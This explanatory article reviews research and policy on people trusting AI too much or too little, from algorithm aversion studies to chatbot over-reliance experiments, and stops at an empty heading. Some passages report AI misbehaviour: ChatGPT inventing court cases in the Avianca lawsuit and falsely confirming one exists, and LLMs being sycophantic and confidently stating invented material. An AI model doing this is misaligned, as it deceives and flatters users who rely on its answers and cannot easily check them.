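# How the debate over trusting AI too much or too little shifted after ChatGPT

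## What over-trust and under-trust are and how they are measured

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept an AI system's output that is wrong, and under-reliance when they reject an output that is right and better than their own judgment. The matching attitudes are over-trust, which is more confidence in a system than its performance warrants, and under-trust, which is less. Researchers and governments have worried about both, though rarely equally, and the balance of their concern shifted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Whether users' behaviour also changed depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

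*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both over-trust and under-trust in an experiment with used cars. The researchers showed 240 people listings from a German car-sales website and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Each listing came with a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the listings so that the verdict was right 75% of the time, judged against answers from three car experts. Out of every 100 judgments, participants rejected right advice in about 21 (under-trust) and accepted wrong advice in about 15 (over-trust). They were correct about 64% of the time, whereas anyone who agreed with the AI on every car could have expected to be correct 75% of the time.

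These participants did not simply trust the AI too little. They rejected good advice, but they were also bad at catching errors. Of every 100 verdicts, 25 were wrong, and participants went along with about 15 of those, or 61%.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The vocabulary for these failures comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed studies of how people use automation and called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine. Disuse, they wrote, commonly starts with false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity didn't consider how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one reading out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1%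 of normal readings. About ten alarms in eleven will be false, so operators may understandably start to ignore them.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See examined trust as the attitude behind people's use of automation, and described two kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought. Lee and See plotted a person's trust against the automation's capability. Trust that matches capability falls on the diagonal, and they called it calibrated trust. Over-trust lies above the diagonal, and distrust, or under-trust, lies below it. They also wanted trust to discriminate between a system's functions, because a person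 can have roughly the right confidence in a system overall and still be unable to tell which functions it performs well and which badly.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as how reliable it is for the task at hand. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and reliance is what the person does. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can make a system safer and more accurate but cannot program anyone's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have.

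Surveys mostly ask about trust, while experiments often record reliance, which is a large part of why their results can disagree. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People can also rely on a system they don't fully trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's weak mathematics and its hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), yet relied on it heavily because it was available when people were not. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgments about as much after hearing from either.

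*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how much people say they trust an AI model and how much they rely on it. Each of 123 students had five text conversations with an OpenAI model about reasoning questions, and the researchers revealed the right answer after every one. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it still talked these students out of their own answer 61% of the time. That figure overstates the model's influence, because the researchers had picked questions for that round on which the students felt unsure, and they put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow such an adviser in real life, the same students gave it 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings alone would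 have shown distrust and missed a good deal of reliance.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores respond to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predict people's intention to rely on it, but concludes that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached much the same view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, after reviewing 22 experiments. A poll showing a fall in trust in AI is therefore weak evidence that people have begun rejecting good answers, and it does not even show under-trust unless we also know how good the systems are.

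### The two error rates

When the right answer is known, two rates describe users' errors: *r*, the share of right outputs they reject, and *w*, the share of wrong outputs they accept. Both would be zero for a user who judged every output correctly. In the car experiment, *r* was about 28% and *w* was about 61%.

Because *r* and *w* are rates, not counts, two groups with similar values can make different mixes of errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two leading candidate answers. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so *r* was 23% and *w* was 61%, very close to the car buyers' rates. But this model was right on 46 questions and wrong on 76. At those rates, one pass through the questions produces about 11 wrongful rejections and 46 wrongful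 acceptances, whereas wrongful rejections were the more common error among the car buyers. The two groups behaved in much the same way, and their errors differed mostly because of how often the AI was right.

The two rates also tend to move in opposite directions. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the plainest display showed participants only the AI's overall verdict. The fullest also showed what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications, with an explanation for each. Between the plainest display and the fullest, *r* fell from 32% to 23% and *w* rose from 56% to 65%, though the statistical evidence for the rise is weaker. Reporting *r* alone would have made the fullest display look like a clear success. Accuracy did improve, from 62% to 67%, but only because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at telling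 good advice from bad.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can accept advice in part, and researchers use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer first values a car at €10,000, an AI suggests €14,000, and the buyer settles on €11,000. The buyer has moved €1,000 of a possible €4,000, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, one means adopting it fully, and a negative weight means moving away from it.

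Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the measure to Harvey and Fischer in 1997. They report that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, while general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk had a mean weight of about 0.54. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people weight each estimate by how precise they believe it to be, a weight of *W* implies that they consider the advice *W*/(1 − *W*) times as precise as their own first estimate. A weight of 0.30 therefore implies that they consider the advice 0.43 times as precise, and a weight of 0.54 about 1.2 times.

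This measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and erratic when the two are close. A buyer who starts at €10,000, hears €10,100 and ends at €10,300 has a weight of 3. Researchers often clip such values to between zero and one, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide how strongly the advice influenced people. A bigger problem is that the weight measures how far someone moved, not whether they should have. If the car in the first example was worth €14,000, a weight of 0.25 was too low, but if it was worth €9,000, any positive weight was too high.

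All of these measures suit chatbots less well than a verdict on a car. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and produce text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that LLM users go back and forth over many turns, so there may be no single moment of acceptance, and that an answer can be partly right. It is also unclear whether a user who adopts the model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. They suggest supplementary measures, such as comparing the user's drafts with the final text, tracking whether users check sources, and planting errors in controlled studies to see who catches them.

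### What the errors cost

Which error deserves more attention depends on the system's accuracy and on the cost of each mistake, as well as on the two rates. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c_u* the cost of a wrongful rejection and *c_o* the cost of a wrongful acceptance. The expected loss per output is then

*a* · *r* · *c_u* + (1 − *a*) · *w* · *c_o*

The left-hand term covers correct outputs that the user rejects, and the right-hand term covers wrong outputs that the user accepts. The following figures are illustrative and assume a user with *r* = 20% and *w* = 40% who receives 100 answers from a system that gets either 80 or 95 right.

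| | 80 of 100 right | 95 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 16 | 19 |
| Wrongful acceptances | 8 | 2 |
| Losses if both errors cost 1 | 16 against 8 | 19 against 2 |
| Losses if a wrongful acceptance costs 10 | 16 against 80 | 19 against 20 |

With the weaker system, wrongful acceptances do more total harm than wrongful rejections if each one is more than twice as harmful. With the stronger system, each one has to be more than 9.5 times as harmful. Someone who puts the ratio at five should therefore worry about over-reliance in the left-hand column and under-reliance in the right-hand one, even though the user hasn't changed. Concern can reasonably shift from one error to the other without any change in human behaviour.

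But the example holds *w* fixed, which is doubtful. People may check less as a system improves, and Parasuraman and Riley listed the reliability of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable system's remaining errors are also harder to spot, because its outputs are more convincing. Jones and colleagues have some direct evidence. In their experiment with feedback, students accepted a false answer 96% of the time from a model that had been right in all four earlier conversations, compared with 71% from one that had been right in half of them. The groups were small, with 24 and 21 people. But if *w* in the example rose in the same proportion, from 40% to about 54%, the losses at 95% accuracy would be 19 and 27, with wrongful acceptance again the larger.

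The formula also penalizes every rejection of a right answer, although a rejection does harm only if the user's own answer is worse. In the car experiment it always was, because there were only two options and rejecting the right one meant choosing the wrong one. But a translator who discards a good machine translation and writes an equally good one has only lost time. Similarly, a person who was already wrong before an AI repeated the mistake counts towards *w*, although the AI changed nothing.

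The usual remedy is to record the user's own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Researchers can then count only the cases where the two answers differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out two measures: how often people who start out wrong switch when the advice is right, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

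Errors counted in this way can look much rarer. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's help. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment at a rate of about 7%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analyses a question-answering contest in which teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped by an AI and were misled by the AIs in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The share of missed chances rose to 64.5% when one of the two available AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they do not show that pathologists or quiz teams are more careful than car buyers. Mishra and colleagues did not ask their participants for a first answer, so their 61% includes everyone who would have misjudged the price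 without AI.

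## Why research and policy before ChatGPT feared that people would reject algorithms

When psychologists coined the term "algorithm aversion", they already had decades of evidence that simple statistical formulas forecast better than people do. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas beat the human judges. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000 and found that formulas were 10% more accurate on average. Many people still trusted their own judgment. When a formula is the better forecaster, people who ignore it make worse forecasts, and *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tried to explain why they do so. The paper used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule, which is very different from a chatbot.

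### The experiments that named algorithm aversion

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a business-school admissions officer. They read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, about each of a series of real MBA students and predicted the student's percentile on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and later promotions and raises. The researchers had also built a statistical model from the same data, and told participants that it was the work of thoughtful analysts.

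Participants were first randomly assigned to four groups for a practice stage. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off it was. The third saw both their own errors and the model's, and a control group skipped the stage. Before forecasting for ten more students, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted forecast that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

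Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with variations. In Study 2, every participant saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b were run online with a different task. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and could earn a bonus for a single forecast. In Study 4, the alternative to the model was another participant.

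| Study | Task | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Average bonus, model against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.78 against $1.38 |
| 2 | MBA students | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles | $1.77 against $1.09 |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | $0.48 against $0.31 |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | $0.49 against $0.30 |
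| 4 | MBA students | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.79 against $1.38 |

In all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Across the five studies, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model do better. Even those people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in Study 3a this difference could have been due to chance.

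The effect was much stronger in Study 1 than in the two airline studies. The paper's test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and betting on the human in Study 1, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. That larger lead may not explain the weaker effect, because the airline studies also used different people and a different bonus. But the lead in Study 1 was hard to see. Even the model came within five percentiles of the actual result only about 18% of the time, and only 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

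People who saw the model perform were right to lose some confidence in it. In Study 3b, the control group expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had seen it perform expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Experience therefore reduced their over-trust, but it also made them more likely to under-rely on the model. The right bet depended on whether the model was better than the human, and most people could apparently believe that it was and still be put off by its errors. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55%, still a majority, of those who had.

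This design was well suited to detecting rejection. The researchers knew the true outcomes, so they could calculate what each choice would have earned. Participants saw the model's errors one at a time, next to the right answers. The model was better on average in every condition of every study, so betting on the human was always the worse choice. Because choosing the model was never a mistake, the experiments could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

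Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they do not see the errors. Patients, for example, often do not see the errors of an algorithm their doctor consults.

### From a finding to a bias that needed a cure

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey soon looked for remedies. Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reported three studies on how to reduce aversion and concluded that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. They called aversion "a major challenge for any organization" that wants accurate forecasts. They cited Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms, in which many firms did not forecast with algorithms and those that did made fewer errors. But firms that adopt algorithms may well be better run in other ways, which could also explain the difference.

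Reviewers then gathered the evidence under the new name "algorithm aversion". Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, covered 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018 and defined aversion as a reluctance to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". They sorted the proposed causes and solutions into five themes, including people's expectations, incentives and wish to keep control over decisions, and called for a research programme to resolve the problem. Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *What influences algorithmic decision-making?*, reviewed 80 empirical studies of what they described as a behavioural anomaly. They found that researchers had paid much more attention to the algorithm and the person using it than to the task.

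The definition of algorithm aversion meanwhile widened. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, treated aversion as "a biased assessment" of algorithms. According to *Algorithm aversion*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt, the broader definition extends beyond forecasting to how people evaluate and use algorithms in general. In one of its examples, people feel worse about a mistake in hiring or lending when an algorithm makes it than when a colleague does.

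The wider definition also includes preferences for a human when there is no clear evidence about whether the human or the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst and colleagues could establish that the algorithm people rejected made better forecasts, but a researcher who asks people whether they would rather have a human or a computer screen their job application usually cannot show which is better at it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, separate out these "softer" forms of aversion. Such a preference may be a bias or a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar system.

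### Trust as a condition of uptake

European policymakers also worried that too little trust would slow the adoption of AI. In February 2020 the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* set out options for regulating AI. The Commission described distrust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside too little investment and too few skilled people, but gave no source for the claim. It called trustworthiness a prerequisite for uptake and argued that clear European rules would build trust among consumers and businesses and speed up adoption. It also wanted hospitals, transport services and other public bodies to start using AI quickly.

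The European Commission treated public distrust of algorithms as having some basis, whereas the psychologists had treated it as an error. In its White Paper, the Commission wrote that citizens fear being powerless to defend their rights when an algorithm makes decisions in ways they cannot see. It gave evidence that they had something to fear, such as facial-analysis programs that often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. It proposed making the systems more trustworthy by setting requirements for training data, accuracy and human oversight in high-risk uses. But an official who attributes low uptake to a lack of trust will tend to count more trust as progress, and the Commission wrote little about users who might trust a system too much.

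Some replies accepted the link between trust and growth. The research centre GovAI warned in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needed to flourish.

In *Input on the European Commission White Paper "On Artificial Intelligence"*, the Stanford students and researchers Schaake, Appel and colleagues (2020) objected that the Commission had not addressed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. They feared that operators who come to expect a certain result would gradually drop their quality controls, leaving a blind spot in how whole organisations manage risk. They recommended that the information given to users include training on automation bias. The group wrote in a personal capacity, and the point takes up about one page of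 their 23-page reply.

Article 14 of the Commission's draft EU AI Act, from April 2021, required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the draft called automation bias. They also had to be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. In the same document, the Commission said it also aimed to give people the confidence to embrace AI. Being aware of a bias does not guarantee that people will resist it, and the clause covered only high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

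### Research that pointed the other way

Psychologists also disagreed about whether people reject algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that measured how far people changed their estimates after receiving advice. Lay people moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for guesses about a photograph, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction, even though participants knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the result, and they expected the opposite, which suggests how settled the belief in aversion had become.

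The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Nor had Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had more confidence in the model than in the human in all four studies that included such a group (in Study 3b, 3.75 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the choice offered in most of the 2015 experiments. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. So people may well begin by favouring an algorithm over a stranger, and turn against it when they see it err or when it competes with their own judgment. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, who had earlier treated aversion as a bias, analysed both responses together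 in *An Integrative Perspective on Algorithm Aversion and Appreciation in Decision-Making* (2024).

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seem objective. Presenting a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

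Human-factors researchers documented over-reliance long before 2015. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse than people who didn't. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it. The researchers made the aid fail when a careful person could have caught the failure, so their experiment could reveal over-reliance in a way that the 2015 design could not.

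In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft published *Overreliance on AI*, a review of this kind of evidence by Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022). They drew on about 60 papers from several fields, roughly as many as Burton and colleagues had found on aversion. They pointed out that policymakers who call for human oversight are making users the last line of defence against AI failures, and that users who over-rely on AI are poor at catching those failures. They also noted that the resulting errors can eventually make people lose trust in AI, so over-reliance could later lead people to use it too little. Researchers therefore already had a substantial literature on over-reliance when chatbots arrived, but it had influenced how psychologists, marketing researchers and policymakers described the public's relationship with algorithms less than the work on aversion had.

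### What the pooled experiments show

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, later measured how strong the aversion had been. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect size, *d*, was −0.21, meaning that responses to the AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI about 56% of the time. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from strong aversion to strong appreciation.

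Aversion was weaker in the more recent experiments, averaging −0.42 in articles published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those published from 2020 on. ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the change, because the newest articles in the data date from 2023 and researchers had probably run most of those experiments before ChatGPT existed. The averages also compare different experiments on different tasks. Aversion was about −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.12 in operations and management, so a shift toward studying business tasks could shrink the average even if people's attitudes stayed the same.

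If there was a real change in this period, it was clearer in people's judgments of an AI's competence than in their behaviour. Judgments of competence went from −0.31 in 2015–2019 to almost zero, while behaviour, such as choosing or using the AI, went only from −0.32 to −0.19.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and the mix of comparisons in their data gives this some support. About 81% of the effects came from comparing an AI with a human expert, and these averaged −0.27. When the human was not an expert, the average was 0.01. The average was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and a negligible −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. Only 35 of the 440 effects came from experiments in which the AI was identifiably better than the human, and their average of −0.11 was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of what the literature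 called aversion was therefore a mild preference for human experts over machines of equal, inferior or unspecified ability, and that preference is not clearly a mistake.

The researchers also report smaller effects in more lifelike experiments, but their evidence for this is less convincing. The average effect was −0.16 with real incentives and −0.22 without, a difference that could easily be chance, and the 21 effects from field settings were no smaller than the rest.

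In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, one author's business school, coders rated every situation on both conditions. The effect size (*d*) was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held, and −0.50 in favour of humans elsewhere. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example that meets both conditions, and therapy and job interviews as examples that do not meet both.

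This reconciles the 2015 and 2019 findings and refines Castelo and colleagues' point about tasks. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, whether a task was objective or subjective made little difference (−0.19 against −0.26). The two meta-analyses differ on robots, however. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots (−0.83), though from only 13 effects, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms.

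Neither the 0.27 nor the −0.50 measures how often people judged wrongly. People who prefer a human to a less capable AI are judging correctly, while those who prefer an AI that only seems capable may rely on it too much. The articles in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* date from 2000 to 2022, so participants were almost always judging a statistical model, a robot or a written description of an AI, not a system that could hold a conversation.

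## Why attention moved to false answers that users accept

Many participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments saw the model's errors straight away. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement may not learn for weeks that the answer was wrong, or may never learn. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to use algorithms when they learn of errors late or never.

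Earlier researchers often studied systems that an employer, a hospital or an experimenter had given people, so they naturally asked whether people would use them. Most ChatGPT users, by contrast, chose it themselves. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 US adults for Elon University in May 2026 and found that 65% had used an LLM in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among ChatGPT users, 55% used it only for personal reasons and 6% only for business. These people did not need persuading to use AI, though choosing a tool doesn't mean accepting its mistakes.

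The output changed too, because a statistical model gives a number, whereas an LLM can give an argument with sources. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that LLMs present invented material in the same fluent, often confident language as accurate material. LLMs also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with what the user already believes, so people can mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Training can strengthen both tendencies, because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. Because a chatbot will attempt almost any task, a user who has seen it write good code may expect equally good medical advice.

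### How a developer, a court and a standards agency saw the problem

In March 2023, within four months of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI included a section on over-reliance in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the new model's risks. GPT-4 still made up facts, and did so more convincingly than earlier models, partly because it could surround a false detail with accurate ones. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models improved, because mistakes would become harder to spot and users would check less.

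Some of OpenAI's early studies also suggested that when GPT-4 hedged, users came to trust its cautious manner, even though it did not reliably flag the limits of its knowledge. The section contains no figures, mentions under-reliance only in passing, and leaves much of the remedy to developers who build on the model.

That same month, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief that relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel (2023) explained how this happened in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had limited access to federal cases and had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family. He assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, then asked for supporting cases, which it produced.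 Schwartz later said that the cases had looked authentic, with captions, detailed facts and judges from the right courts. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

The case became a standard example of over-reliance, though Castel punished the lawyers for more than that. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the citations. Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions and failed to find it, but said nothing. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz. The false citations came to light within two weeks only because Avianca's lawyers had good reason to look them up, whereas most people who ask a chatbot a question have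 no opponent to check the answer.

The US government's standards agency, NIST, still worried about both too much trust and too little. In July 2024 it published a voluntary guide for organisations, the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which sets out 12 risks. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", covers algorithm aversion as well as automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. The profile discusses aversion first, warning that experts may be unnecessarily averse to generative AI and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. It links to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's paper, applying a finding about statistical forecasts to a very different technology.

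But NIST gave more space to false answers. It listed "confabulation", its word for hallucination, as a separate risk, and warned that users may believe false content because it sounds confident or comes with invented reasoning and citations. Like OpenAI, NIST expected people to rely on the technology too much as it became more reliable. It also said the scale of the harm was difficult to estimate.

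Some commentators went further. *In AI We Trust — Too Much?*, a 2024 column by a technology researcher in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes experiments from 2011 in which people followed a robot away from the exit during a staged fire, even when it had earlier led them to the wrong room. The columnist concludes that "people don't generally under-trust" technology, and notes that nobody calls for a ban on flying after a plane crash. This conclusion is too broad, because people in a smoke-filled corridor have little time to think, and the 2015 experiments had shown people rejecting a better forecaster when they had time to consider the choice.

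Researchers who design visual explanations of AI describe a similar shift in their field. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) write in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that the field set out to increase trust, partly because it assumed people were critical users who were unlikely to adopt AI. They now want visualisations that also counter over-reliance. Their evidence is largely their own observations, such as clinicians who trusted a healthcare model unconditionally when the team knew that some of its predictions were wrong. That model did not generate text, so fluent language cannot be the only cause of over-reliance.

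Marai and colleagues also cite a German court that in 2026 held Google directly liable for false statements it published in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users already knew not to trust such information blindly. Castel, by contrast, had held the user responsible for checking.

### Counting over-reliance incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing over-reliance should be central to LLM research. As part of their case, they looked for over-reliance in 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Three language models classified each incident from its title and description, and an incident counted as over-reliance only if all three labeled it that way. The total was 147, or about 11%.

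The number of over-reliance incidents rose as AI spread, but the researchers described their share of all incidents as "sustained". The rising number suggests that more people are being harmed this way, or that more people are reporting it. The share gives little reason to think that over-reliance has grown faster than other AI problems, such as biased decisions and scams. The yearly totals could have risen simply because people were using more AI, so they don't show that ChatGPT made people more gullible. They also include every kind of AI system, not only LLMs.

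The labels are rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand, and the labels matched the models' on 78. The reported scores imply that the researcher and the models each labelled 37 incidents as over-reliance but agreed on only 26 of them, so the researcher found 11 cases among the 63 incidents that the models had not labelled as over-reliance. If the rest of the database is similar, the models missed about 200 cases and the true total is closer to 310 than to 147. That estimate is uncertain because the paper also says that the models had labelled 50 incidents in the sample as over-reliance, not 37. Ibrahim and colleagues say that the labels can describe a trend but would need more checking before anyone used them to test for a change at a particular date. The labels therefore cannot show whether the release of ChatGPT made a difference.

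The researchers also concede that the known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute the limited evidence partly to a lack of suitable measures. That is plausible, but the unmeasured problem could as easily be small as large.

### Experiments with wrong answers

Experiments give more direct evidence, and several suggest that users have trouble telling good answers from bad ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read its explanations. It groups answers by confidence and measures how far each group's confidence is from the share of answers that are right. For example, if people are 90% sure of a set of answers and 60% are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. The average gap was much larger for people than for the models, mainly because people were often highly confident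 in wrong answers. The models' confidence scores therefore contained information about reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

Help can also make people more confident in their mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether factual claims were true. Their confidence was low without help, but when they were given retrieved passages or a model's explanation, it generally averaged above 0.6 on a scale from zero to one, even when they were wrong.

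*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects people from accepting false AI answers. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received them with deliberate errors that the researchers had put into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

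Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if that group did as well as the first on the other half, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The course did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

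People do respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

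The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So an AI may not lose much business by failing at things people find easy, at least when users can see its overall record.

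The bids also fell by less than the tool's record seemed to justify. To someone who cares only about average winnings, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45 per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25, a drop of $0.20. Anthis and colleagues observed a drop of $0.06. The low bids for the better tool look like under-reliance, but participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked the gamble. They had also seen a summary of the tool's error rate, which chatbot users do not normally get.

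### Do these experiments plant too many errors?

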